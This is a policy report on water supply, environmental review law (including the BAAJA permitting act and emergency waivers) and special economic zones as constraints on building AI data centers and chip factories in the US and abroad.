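Arizona regulates groundwater separately from surface water. Its 1980 Groundwater Management Act created Active Management Areas, which now include Phoenix and Tucson. According to Fennemore's *Arizona Is Trending Towards Increased Groundwater Regulation in Rural Arizona*, pumping from a large well in these areas requires a right that predates the law, a utility's right to serve its own area, or a permit. The Arizona Department of Water Resources lists two kinds of older right for industry. One comes with land retired from farming, and the other can be sold apart from the land. A company can also apply for a general industrial use permit.

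In 2023 Arizona stopped approving new subdivisions around Phoenix that rely on groundwater, because housing developers there have to show a 100-year water supply. This doesn't necessarily stop data centers. According to Compute Law Blog, an industrial permit can let a data center pump its own water outside a city's service area without that proof.

Outside the managed areas, Arizona landowners may pump whatever they need for "reasonable and beneficial use", according to an Arizona Capitol Times story about a Saudi-owned farm. A data center there might need no groundwater permit at all, but the state may later regulate the area, as it did in January 2026 when it made the Ranegras Plain, where the farm operates, a new managed area. Owners of larger wells there must measure and report what they pump, and farmers generally can't irrigate new land, according to Western Water's *Saudi farm faces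 regulation with new groundwater management area* (2026).

### How a site gets its water in practice

Few data centers have to obtain water rights or permits themselves, because they buy water from a city. Microsoft says it buys its cooling water from local utilities and pays for the infrastructure it needs. The city holds the water rights, so a project depends on whether the utility will sign a contract. Phoenix requires new customers who want more than 500,000 gallons a day to meet 30 percent of their demand with recycled or conserved water. A 100-megawatt site would be over that limit if it used 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, and well under it at 0.34 liters.

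Marana, near Tucson, bars its water department from supplying drinking water to data centers, according to the Public Affairs Council (2026). Developers there have to find another source, such as treated wastewater. Amazon uses recycled water at 24 data centers and plans to do so at more than 120 American locations by 2030, according to its *Water stewardship* page. Microsoft gets 74 percent of its water in Quincy, Washington, and 79 percent in San Antonio from recycled or other non-drinking sources.

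Cooling data centers with treated wastewater spares drinking water, but in deserts that wastewater is often already in use. The Palo Verde nuclear plant west of Phoenix uses the area's wastewater for cooling, and cities store some underground for later. If a data center evaporates water that would have been stored, the town loses a future supply, even though its current supply is unaffected.

### Tucson, Santiago and Aragón

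In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data center planned in surrounding Pima County. Annexation would have let the city's utility supply the site with water. The developer had offered to build a pipeline for treated wastewater but wanted drinking water until the pipeline was ready. After the vote, the developer continued the project with a sealed, air-cooled design that didn't need the city's water for cooling.

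The refusal changed the cooling system and probably raised electricity demand, but it didn't stop the data center, which is scheduled to be finished in 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The dispute continued after the redesign. In July 2026, a Tucson recycling business stopped selling water to the construction crews after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). In September, Pima County supervisors voted 3–2 for a 120-day moratorium on data centers while they wrote new zoning rules (Casanova, 2026, *Pima County supervisors approve data center moratorium*).

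In 2020 Google won environmental approval for a data center in the Cerrillos district of Santiago, Chile, that would have taken up to 169 litres a second from an aquifer under a city in long-term drought. Residents organised against it, and in February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval and told Google to take into account how climate change would affect the aquifer. Later that year, Google said it would start a new approval process with an air-cooled design. Air cooling answered the objection, but the change came more than four years after the first approval.

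In December 2024, Amazon asked for permission to use 48 percent more water at three existing data centers in Aragón, in northern Spain, partly because it expected hotter weather. Its planned new sites there had licences for about 756 million litres a year, roughly half of what a 100-megawatt data center would use at 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. The region's farms use far more. Campaigners still made water central to their opposition, under the name Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("Your Cloud Is Drying Up My River"), while the regional government backed the expansion as a project of general interest.

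### Chip factories in Phoenix and Taiwan

Chip factories have fewer ways to save water than data centers, because air cooling can't replace the water used to rinse wafers. TSMC's first factory in Phoenix needs about 4.7 million gallons a day, four times as much as the 100-megawatt data center in the calculation above, and the company is building several more. A treatment plant due in 2028 should eventually let the site reuse about 90 percent of its water, leaving the city to supply the rest.

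Taiwan's government rationed water in 2021, during the island's worst drought in more than half a century. No typhoon had made landfall the year before. The government cut off irrigation to about 74,000 hectares, around a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated farmland, and compensated the farmers. In the worst-hit areas, households lost running water two days a week and large industrial users had to cut consumption by 15 percent. TSMC trucked in water and kept its factories running until the rains came.

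Taiwan's transfer of water from farms to chipmakers during a drought is good evidence that a government will do this when chips are a national priority. The government did it within months and without building anything. But a drought emergency is temporary, and Taiwan's government already controlled the irrigation system. An official trying to do the same in Arizona would have to deal with farmers who own water rights, tribes with some of the oldest claims, and courts that enforce both.

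### The Colorado River after 2026

Phoenix and Tucson get much of their water from the Colorado River through a canal. In a shortage, the canal's water has lower priority than California's, a condition Arizona accepted in 1968 in return for federal help building the canal. When the first formal shortage began in 2022, farmers in Pinal County, between the two cities, lost most of their canal water while the cities kept theirs. A data center that buys water from a city has the same priority as the city.

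The Colorado River shortage rules in force since 2007 expire at the end of 2026, and the seven states on the river failed to agree on new ones. On August 21 the federal government imposed its own, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). A ten-year framework sets the range of what federal managers can do, but the detailed guidelines cover only 2027 and 2028. The river's two main reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, had just hit record lows. Cohen (2026) reported in July, in *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*, that three states could have to cut their water use under the plan.

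Arizona has lost access to nearly 30 percent of its share of the Colorado River, according to ServerNews' *Проект ЦОД Project Blue в Аризоне обострил спор* (2026), which summarised reporting by The Verge. The full share is 2.8 million acre-feet a year, so the loss would be around 800,000, enough for more than 600 data centers using about 1,300 acre-feet each. Researchers interviewed for Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026) said data centers weren't responsible for the shortage so far, though they couldn't determine how much water each site used. Still, a company that signs a supply contract in Phoenix in 2027 will know the river's detailed rules for only two years of a building's much longer life.

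### When water is a hard limit

The price of water almost never stops a data center from being built. At $3,000 an acre-foot, roughly what desalinated seawater costs in California, a data center that used 1,280 acre-feet a year would pay about $3.8 million for water. Electricity for the same servers would cost about $61 million at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. A company with that budget can outbid nearly any farmer for water, if the law lets the farmer sell.

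A lack of capacity is more serious. If a small town's treatment plant has no room for another large customer on the hottest day, paying more won't help until somebody expands the plant, and that work can determine when the project is finished. The developer can avoid the wait by installing dry coolers, but only if it can get the extra power they need. Water is most likely to be a hard limit where power is also short, or where a plant needs water for something other than cooling.

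Very fast growth would make evaporative cooling impossible in the desert long before it used up the land. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, 100 gigawatts of servers would evaporate 1.28 million acre-feet of water a year, nearly half of Arizona's full share of the Colorado River. Cutting use to 0.34 litres would allow two to three more doublings of computing, which might take less than three years if computing doubled annually. After that, new sites would have to use dry cooling or go somewhere wetter. Water would limit how companies cool their servers, and it would slightly limit how many they run by raising their electricity bills.

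ITIF calls water "a convenient hook" for wider opposition to data centers and AI, because it gives opponents a way into procedures that can delay or ban a project. Project Blue partly fits that description, since people kept fighting it after it gave up city water for cooling. But companies have helped create suspicion by keeping their water figures secret. In Texas, which welcomes data centers, Governor Greg Abbott ordered penalties in September 2026 for those that evade mandatory reporting of their water use, according to Urbano.

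## Laws and emergency powers that override environmental review

Counties control most zoning and states decide who may take water, so the federal government has concentrated on speeding up the reviews its own agencies carry out under NEPA. Governments can shorten or skip a review in five main ways: exempting a project, setting a deadline, limiting lawsuits, moving the decision to a higher level of government, or declaring an emergency.

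### What each method can remove

An exemption saves the most time, but it covers only the decisions that the law names. In October 2024 President Biden signed a law that exempted the federal funding of many subsidised chip factories from NEPA review. A factory qualified if its builder had started construction by the end of 2024, received only loans, or received a grant worth no more than a tenth of the cost. The exemption did not cover the federal permit that Micron needed to fill wetlands for its complex near Syracuse, and officials did not finish the project's environmental impact statement until November 2025.

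A deadline keeps the review but shortens it, if the agency has enough staff to finish in time. Limits on lawsuits help after approval, when the risk of being sued may still deter a developer from building.

Preemption, in which a higher level of government displaces the rules of a lower one, is the most direct way around a county that refuses to approve a project. Congress has used it for gas pipelines and cell towers, which neighbours often dislike. A federal certificate for an interstate gas pipeline overrides local zoning and lets the company take land along the route, and a 1996 law bars towns from refusing cell towers over fears about radio waves. States can also preempt their own towns. Since November 2024, developers in Michigan have been able to seek approval for a large wind or solar farm from the state utility regulator if a township refuses a project that meets state standards.

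Governments don't always use their override powers. In 2005 Congress let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approve transmission lines in certain corridors when states withheld approval. A court narrowed that power in 2009 and Congress restored it in 2021, but by 2025 FERC had not issued any permits using that power.

### How BAAJA passed

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act uses four of the five methods. It followed several earlier attempts in Congress. Talks between the parties collapsed in December 2024 over changes to NEPA, according to the Washington Examiner's *New bipartisan bill aimed at red tape crimping energy and infrastructure projects*. A year later the House passed the SPEED Act, a narrower NEPA bill, by 221 to 196, according to Axios' *House passes permitting bill, but Senate plans big changes* (2025). That month the Interior Department halted five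 offshore wind farms, and the Senate's two leading Democratic negotiators suspended talks in protest.

The wind dispute helps explain the bargain. Republicans wanted fewer reviews and lawsuits, while Democrats wanted more transmission lines and some protection from a president who cancels permits for projects he dislikes. Two senators from each party introduced BAAJA on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, with 15 Democrats in favour (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The only Republicans against it were Mike Rounds and Josh Hawley, who had called for a pause on data centers. The House then passed it 249–176, and President Trump signed it on December 3.

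### Fewer reviews and stricter deadlines

BAAJA would exempt more actions from NEPA review by expanding the list of those that don't count as a "major Federal action." It would also make a full study easier to avoid when NEPA does apply. Under the bill as introduced, an agency could combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project, or rely on a state or tribal review that is "functionally equivalent" to a federal one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026).

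How much environmental review the bill removes depends on who decides whether a state's review is equivalent to the federal one. California's review is demanding enough to replace the federal one without much loss. Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, objected that it set no standard for the quality of the state review.

Agencies have 180 days, or until about June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures. They also face deadlines for nearly every stage of a review, which developers can enforce in court. When an agency misses a deadline, its senior career staff may have to spend at least half of each week on the late project. If the delay continues, the head of the agency is barred from traveling more than 25 miles from the office on official business. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) points out that a staff shortage does not excuse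 a missed deadline. The federation doubts that strict deadlines will do much unless Congress also funds more reviewers.

### Limits on lawsuits

| | Usual rule before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | Six years | 150 days |
| Who may sue | Anyone the decision harms, over any issue that someone raised in comments | Only people who commented, over issues they raised themselves |
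| First court | Usually a district court | Usually a federal appeals court |
| Halting work during the case | A judge could order it | No halt for a NEPA violation |
| If the study proves inadequate | A judge could cancel the approval | The approval stays in force while the agency corrects the study |

The rule about comments doesn't apply to projects whose comment period ended before the Act took effect, according to *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, a paper by the Democrats on ENR and EPW, the two Senate committees that wrote the bill.

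The 150-day limit on suing should change little, even though it is much shorter than six years, because most opponents already sue sooner. Bookbinder agrees that it is "not as much of a problem as it may seem". The rule about comments is harsher because it lets people sue only over issues they raised themselves. If a fishing club warns of a danger to a river but can't afford a lawyer, a neighbour who wrote only about noise can't sue over the river, however badly the agency handled it.

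The last two rows of the table matter most to a developer deciding whether to build during a lawsuit. Some developers used to wait for the ruling, and a typical case took well over a year. Now a court that finds a NEPA study inadequate can only send it back to the agency and leave the permit in force, so the developer can keep building. This remedy, called remand without vacatur, was previously one option among several.

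Three things reduce the practical effect. Opponents usually sue under several laws at once, and a judge can still halt a project that violates, for example, the Endangered Species Act, though opponents must now show a "substantial likelihood" of winning. Courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over flawed studies, especially after the Supreme Court told them in May 2025, in a case about a Utah oil railway, to defer to agencies on NEPA. Sending cases straight to appeals courts removes a stage of litigation, but lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* cautioned that this may not speed up results.

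The deadlines and the limits on lawsuits reinforce each other. An agency that rushed a study used to risk having a court overturn the permit, as the Obama administration's critics argued when it hurried solar farms through review. Under BAAJA, a rushed study meets the deadline without putting the permit at risk. *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (Sankar, 2026), written by a lawyer at Earthjustice, argues that this makes NEPA nearly impossible to enforce, especially against officials acting in bad faith.

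C2ES Action, a clean energy lobbying group that backed the bill, commissioned a reply from the law firm Arnold & Porter. The firm concludes that NEPA reviews will remain part of the evidence that agencies use to defend their permits under other laws (C2ES Action, 2026). This is plausible for a pipeline that crosses rivers and endangered species' habitat, but less reassuring where the main harm is noise or traffic, which other federal laws may not cover.

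### Permits that later governments can't easily cancel

Section 1401 of BAAJA bars federal agencies from changing or revoking certain permits in ways that would stop a project from being built or running at normal capacity. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supported the bill, describes the section in *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) as a response to political abuse that threatens all infrastructure projects. A company won't spend billions on a wind farm, or on a gas plant for a data center, if the next president can revoke its permit.

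Nine state attorneys general (2026) wrote to Senate leaders in October that parts of the bill would intrude on states' rights. By a second letter on November 9, the group had grown to 17, according to C2ES Action. They feared that section 1401 would lock future administrations into unlawful permits that no court had ever examined. According to Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the protection covers many kinds of projects besides energy, including data centers on public land, and makes no exception for permits that a later administration finds its predecessor issued illegally.

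Arnold & Porter's lawyers reply that section 1401 exempts any action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", as well as court orders. They also think that routine inspections and most penalties fall outside the ban, and that the section protects only final permits.

If the exemption is as broad as Arnold & Porter suggests, a hostile administration could probably find some law to cite to stop a wind farm, and the section would give developers much less certainty. If it is narrow, the attorneys general have good reason to worry. Courts will have to decide how broad it is, and until they do, investors may not treat the new permits as much safer than the old ones.

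Opponents read section 1402 of the Act as letting developers collect 50 to 100 percent of their construction costs from taxpayers if the government starts denying their type of project much more often. Such payments would give officials a strong reason to keep approving these projects.

### Making data centers pay for the grid

BAAJA loosens rules for builders in general but adds one for data centers. Section 2107 makes utilities charge data centers more for using transmission lines and use the extra money to lower other customers' charges. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimates that data centers would pay about $55 billion, $35 billion more than under current policy. Senator Martin Heinrich's office, which used the estimate to promote the bill, said it covers ten years.

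The additional $3.5 billion a year is about a third of the price of one $10 billion campus. Spread across the whole industry, it should hardly slow construction. It could even help, because higher electricity bills are among neighbours' most common complaints.

The protection covers only electricity, as Kircher and Cha (2026) point out in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*. If a utility extends a gas pipeline to a data center that generates its own power, households that heat with gas could still pay for part of the extension.

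On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a follow-up bill by unanimous consent that may create a larger gap by exempting data centers used mainly for internet access, telecommunications and similar services. In an analysis quoted in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026), Earthjustice warns that courts might read the exemption to cover all cloud computing and even AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude, though it calls the effect uncertain. The House was expected to vote on the bill on December 8, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

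### What BAAJA leaves alone

The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the November version of the bill, has section titles covering environmental review, water pollution, endangered species, nuclear licensing, transmission, energy on federal land and historic sites, but none on local zoning. The new law would leave in place Prince William County's refusal to open nearly 2,000 acres to data centers and Warrenton's decision to reverse Amazon's permit. It also doesn't change town noise limits or county moratoriums.

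The bill's changes to wetland permits may be its most useful part for a data center on private land. The Army Corps of Engineers issues "nationwide permits" that approve whole categories of small projects in advance, so a builder who needs to fill a ditch can avoid an individual review. The Institute for Progress says the bill's aims include making these permits more certain and reducing lawsuits over them. Environmental groups fear that the Corps could now approve categories of projects for ten years with almost no analysis, possibly including data centers and their gas plants.

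BAAJA also helps sites that already have local approval. It extends FERC's authority to approve interstate transmission lines beyond the few corridors where it applied before, and it requires grid operators to plan new lines and new power plants together at least every two years, according to Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026). Data centers often wait years for a substation or a line, so these changes could shorten projects far more than the NEPA changes do. But FERC would have to start using an authority it has neglected for two decades.

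Camacho (2026), in *Legal Scholars Raise New Alarms About BAAJA*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, lists the bill's treatment of data centers and community input among its harms. Earthjustice praises the transmission reforms as needed to modernise the grid, but objects that the bill treats speed as an overriding aim. Most of the disagreement is about whether a faster grid justifies weaker reviews. In the most-cited modelling, households save $50 to $78 a year, and not until 2040, which is a modest return if a few of the hurried projects do serious damage. C2ES Action's own modelling also shows lower carbon emissions from power plants, a benefit not counted in the household savings.

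### Executive orders and emergency powers

Presidents can act without Congress, but only within existing law. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency and ordered the White House's environmental council to rescind its NEPA regulations. The Interior Department then introduced 28-day emergency procedures. A uranium mine in Utah was the first project to use them. Its owner soon received federal approval but still needed the state's permission to restart the mill that would process the ore.

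The Energy Department has used an older emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, to stop coal plants from closing. In May 2025, eight days before the Campbell plant in Michigan was due to shut down, the department ordered it to keep running, and it has renewed the order repeatedly. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days unless renewed. These orders can help a strained grid by keeping old plants open, but investors would not build a new plant that depended on a renewal every three months.

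In July 2025 Trump signed an order specifically for data centers. It covered projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million, and directed agencies to offer federal land for them. Building on federal land can reduce a hostile county's power over a project, but it also makes the project subject to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

The Bureau of Land Management approved the first data center on federal land, in Nevada, by relying on a review it had completed for a solar plant. Environmental groups appealed, and in September 2026 an appeals board in the Interior Department, the bureau's parent department, suspended the approval. The board found that the groups were likely to show a violation of NEPA, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. Reusing the review therefore delayed the project, though the suspension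 is not a final ruling.

BAAJA might save a similar approval in future. According to the Democratic committee summary, an agency may reuse an analysis prepared for "a different but similar project". But it is easy to dispute that a data center is similar to a solar farm. Both cover a lot of desert, but a data center also makes noise all night and runs diesel generators. The Act's limits on remedies also concern courts, and the board is not a court. If Arnold & Porter is right that section 1401 protects only final permits, an approval still under appeal within the department may be unprotected.

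Executive orders are also easy to undo. The July 2025 order revoked one that Biden had signed six months earlier with the same aim of getting AI data centers built on federal land.

### Two waivers that worked: the border barrier and Germany's gas terminals

Democracies have sometimes removed environmental review altogether in peacetime. In 2005 the US Congress let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any law that the Secretary alone judged to be an obstacle to building barriers and roads on the border. Opponents can bring only constitutional claims, have 60 days to file them, and can appeal only to the Supreme Court. Congress attached the power to a bill that funded the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Senate passed the combined bill 100–0.

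The power works quickly. In October 2007 a federal judge halted a stretch of fence along the San Pedro River in Arizona because the government had not studied the environmental effects adequately. About two weeks later the Secretary, Michael Chertoff, waived NEPA and more than a dozen other laws, and work resumed. Border fencing grew from 119 miles in 2005 to 654 in 2015, though nearly half of the 2015 total stopped only vehicles. Administrations of both parties have used the waiver, including Biden's, which waived 26 federal laws in south Texas in 2023.

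The waiver can't override the constitutional right to payment for land the government takes. In California, Arizona and New Mexico, much of the border strip was already federal land, but in Texas most of it was privately owned. The government filed more than 300 suits there to acquire land, and dozens remained open nearly a decade later.

In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany passed a law that let authorities skip the environmental impact assessment for floating liquefied natural gas terminals if this would help relieve a supply crisis. Russia had supplied about 55 percent of Germany's gas imports the year before, and Germany had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas by sea. The law gave the public one week to inspect the plans and one more to object. Lawsuits went directly to the country's highest administrative court, and building could continue in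 the meantime. The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, opened on December 17, less than seven months after the law took effect.

That speed was possible partly because floating terminals are specialised ships, and Germany could charter existing ones. If shipyards had needed three years to build them, waiving the review would have saved no time. Permanent terminals on land have taken much longer.

Several conditions made these waivers politically possible. Each served a single, specific purpose, covered a limited set of places, and did not affect most people's neighbourhoods. Germans could also see the effect of the emergency in their heating bills, and the law required fossil gas imports through the terminals to end by 2043. Opposition grew as the crisis eased. Residents of the holiday island of Rügen fought a terminal at Mukran, but the government added the site to the law in 2023, the court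 rejected the challenges, and the terminal opened in 2024.

A general waiver for AI infrastructure would lack most of these advantages. It would cover hundreds of private sites, with no end date, for a technology that many of the neighbours distrust. A law that named a dozen large campuses would be closer to the German model, and the race with China would serve as the emergency if voters believed that argument. Congress could also pass such a law without a crisis by attaching it to an unrelated bill, as it did with the border waiver and with BAAJA, which was attached to a tax measure for survivors of sexual assault.

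### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

American leaders have talked about a race with China throughout this period. The White House's July 2025 AI strategy, published on the same day as the data center order, had "Winning the Race" in its title. In those two years the federal government withdrew its NEPA regulations, cut some reviews to a few weeks, proposed letting companies start construction before they had air permits, and then enacted BAAJA.

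States and towns, by contrast, restricted data centers, partly because the federal government was moving so fast. New York paused its permits for large data centers in July 2026, and counties from North Carolina to Arizona adopted moratoria. On November 3, voters in many towns backed tighter limits on data centers. The Senate passed BAAJA 16 days later. Its sponsors had evidently noticed the public anger, since they promoted the bill as a way to make data centers pay their fair share.

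The two trends conflict less than they seem to, because the federal government has mostly given up its own power to delay projects and left the counties' power alone. This carries little political risk for a president. Few voters care how long an Interior Department study takes, but many would notice if a federal official approved a data center that their county had refused.

The administration has been cautious about overriding state rules on data centers, most clearly in an order Trump signed in December 2025 against state AI laws. He said those laws were holding American companies back in the AI race, and the order called for a federal law to override many of them. But it directed the officials drafting that law to leave state rules on data center infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reforms.

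## Special economic zones for AI computing

A government that doesn't want to override every county can instead relax its rules in a few chosen places. A special economic zone is a defined area where a law or official decision applies different taxes, approval steps or regulations. Many countries, most famously China, have used such zones to attract factories. Since 2024, AI companies and think tanks have asked for zones built around data centers.

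### What a zone changes

Some zones only cut taxes on profits, property or imported equipment. Companies inside them need the same permits as everyone else, so their projects cost less but are not built any faster.

Other zones approve land in advance. The government chooses a site, surveys it, settles the zoning and perhaps reserves grid capacity before any company applies. All the rules stay in force, but the builder skips most of the wait for approval. This speeds up a project only if approval would have delayed it.

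The most radical zones suspend rules, for example by waiving environmental review or putting another country's law in place of local law.

A government can usually change only its own rules, so a federal zone on private land wouldn't stop a county from refusing to rezone the site. This is why American proposals so often involve federal land.

### American proposals

The most detailed plan is *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, written by Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and published on rebuilding.tech. It calls for the federal government to pick regions where companies could quickly build clusters of connected computers for AI, each of at least 5 gigawatts. A 5-gigawatt cluster running around the clock would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, nearly a quarter of what all American data centers used in 2024.

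A White House "czar" would choose the regions, looking first at federal land, nuclear sites and retiring coal plants. The government would then use the Defense Production Act to move the zones' orders for gas turbines and transformers to the front of manufacturers' queues, and to lend money for new kinds of power plant. The plan would sharply cut environmental review by using emergency provisions under NEPA, a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act, and a clause in the Defense Production Act that Fist reads as allowing a waiver of NEPA for the most important facilities. It would also use the legal protections for classified information to shield projects from lawsuits.

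In return, the companies would have to protect their AI systems against hackers working for hostile governments. Government testers would try to break into the data centers, and staff with access to sensitive hardware would go through background checks. Fist argues that companies underinvest in security today because a company that spent enough on it would fall behind its rivals.

The bargain depends on companies being able to build much faster in the zone than elsewhere. BAAJA has since loosened federal review nationwide, so the government has less to offer in exchange for security. The White House Council on Environmental Quality has also withdrawn its NEPA regulations, including the emergency rule that Fist cites, though agencies such as the Interior Department have their own emergency procedures.

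OpenAI has asked for similar speed on easier terms. In November 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed "AI Economic Zones" in which the state and federal governments would give states incentives to approve solar arrays, wind farms and reactors faster. In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated the idea to the White House and added tax incentives and exclusions from NEPA, including a possible "national security waiver". Neither version sets a minimum size or security duties for the zones.

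### Zones for factories

The closest real equivalent to the factory zones in *AI 2027* is a planned zone in the Philippines. The American and Philippine governments announced the 4,000-acre zone for AI-powered manufacturing, on the island of Luzon, on April 16, 2026, according to *Trump's Masterstroke in China's Backyard* (2026), a Townhall opinion column that supports the project. The United States will occupy the land rent-free and run it under American common law, with diplomatic immunity like an embassy's, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on Slashdot. The zone's main purpose is to make American supply chains less dependent on China.

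The agreement shows that a zone can replace a whole legal system at once, which is far quicker than negotiating exemptions law by law. However, few governments would hand over that much authority, and the zone covers only 4,000 acres, or about six square miles.

In the United States, Brookings' *How Advanced Industrial Zones can help states thrive in the electro-industrial economy* proposes state-led zones to address worker shortages and slow permitting in clean energy and manufacturing. States control much more of the approval process than the federal government does, so they could remove delays that a federal zone would leave in place.

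### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain announced its first AI Growth Zone in January 2025 at Culham, a fusion research centre in Oxfordshire. It had designated five by the end of January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Applicants must show that each site could support at least 500 megawatts.

The UK's AI Growth Zones suspend almost no rules. When the UK adopted the idea, a planning lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Data centre development at the centre of UK AI plan* pointed out that the government could change planning guidance without a new Act of Parliament. The government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) mostly follows that approach. It proposes that planners in England give the zones significant weight in their decisions. Ministers can also take an application from a council and decide it themselves.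 The largest projects go through a national process that should take 18 months, which the government hopes to cut to 12.

The paper calls grid connection the biggest obstacle, so its more important promises concern power. Zones would get priority when another project leaves the queue, and the grid operator could reserve capacity for them at a particular connection point. Developers might also build their own high-voltage lines. From April 2027, data centers in zones would get an electricity discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and less in northern England. The government expects the package to bring power to sites up to five years sooner.

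The early results are poor. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports figures that the property data firm Search Acumen obtained under freedom of information law. South Oxfordshire, the district around Culham, granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, down from five in 2024 and eight in 2023. North Tyneside, in the North East zone, granted ten, up from four, but many of those projects were under way before the zone existed. These are small numbers from the programme's first year, and developers may still be preparing applications.

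According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), the North East zone added no data centers to those already planned. Ten large data centers there had planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government announced the zone and said it could attract up to £20 billion. EuropeanPowell, a blogger, advised on the campaign report that uncovered this, but the planning dates are easy to check.

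By late 2026, the programme had brought little new computing into operation. Culham Campus' *60 years of fusion at Culham* describes a 1.4-megawatt supercomputer, due to start in October, as an important first step towards the zone. The supercomputer's capacity is about 0.3 percent of the 500 megawatts a zone is supposed to support. A listing by the construction data firm Barbour ABI showed that Culham's 100-megawatt data center had not yet gone to planners and that construction was expected to take five years after approval. In South Wales, the cloud company Nebius has agreed to use capacity at an existing campus in Newport.

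The largest AI campus approved in Britain got its permission outside the programme. Planners approved the site, at Elsham in North Lincolnshire, for up to 1,000 megawatts in March 2026, according to the Royal Geographical Society. Five months later the council was still arguing that the area should become a zone, according to *North Lincolnshire reveals progress in AI growth* (Lepone, 2026). Zone status might still help Elsham get power, but it evidently wasn't needed for planning permission.

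### Federal land in the United States

In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers and power plants, according to GAIN's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025): Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The administration wants to use federal land partly to get around growing local opposition, according to a news summary, SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) still applies to these sites.

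Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant, is one of the sites furthest along. In July 2026 the department picked the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion campus there with 1.8 gigawatts for AI, two gigawatts of new gas plants and a large battery, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The department expects construction to finish in 2031, six years after it chose the site. State regulators must still approve the power agreement, even though the site is federally owned.

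Progress at the other sites has been uneven. In July the department chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a data center with two gigawatts of its own generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). It had added a fifth site, at Portsmouth in Ohio, in March. At Oak Ridge, the department asked companies for proposals in October 2025 but turned them down for the time being, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* in August 2026. The department was still trying to complete and sign the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, so neither site had any computing running.

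### Zones in India and Oman

In May 2025 the Indian state of Chhattisgarh began work at Nava Raipur on what it called the country's first AI special economic zone, planned at 80 megawatts. India's zone law mainly exempts companies from import duties and some taxes. This helps data centers, because imported chips make up most of their cost, but it doesn't shorten the wait for power.

MEA Tech Watch's *Oman Establishes Artificial Intelligence Special Zone to Accelerate Digital Economy Growth* describes a zone that offers infrastructure, incentives and "regulatory support", but does not identify any rule that Oman has lifted or give the zone's computing capacity. MEA Tech Watch comments that countries are packaging AI as an investment product, which seems fair given these details.

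| Zone | Money | Advance approval | Rules suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Compute Zones (proposed) | Federal loans | Government picks sites | NEPA and endangered species rules |
| OpenAI's zones (proposed) | Tax incentives | Faster state permits | Possibly NEPA |
| UK AI Growth Zones | Cheaper electricity | Land and grid capacity held for zones | Almost none |
| US federal sites | None specific to the sites | Government picks sites and owns the land | None, but counties have less say |
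| Luzon | Free land | Site already provided | Philippine law, replaced by American common law |
| Nava Raipur | Lower duties and taxes | Site already provided | None |

### Whether zones add investment or move it

Economists have studied ordinary zones much more than AI zones, and their findings vary with the type of zone. Chinese cities received their zones in different years, so the economist Jin Wang compared cities that had zones with cities that didn't yet. Wang found that a zone raised foreign investment per person by about 22 percent and didn't crowd out domestic investment. But zones created later brought smaller benefits and distorted firms' choice of location more, as one would expect once zones are no longer unusual.

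Britain's earlier enterprise zones, which began in 1981, offered tax relief and simplified planning. An official evaluation found that they had about 126,000 jobs by 1990, of which only around 58,000 were additional. Most of the rest would have existed anyway, often a few miles away.

Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used satellite images of lights at night to estimate the growth of 346 zones in 22 emerging economies. Larger zones tended to grow faster, but tax breaks had little consistent effect. Night lights are a crude measure of output, and would be misleading for a data center, which uses a great deal of electricity but emits little light.

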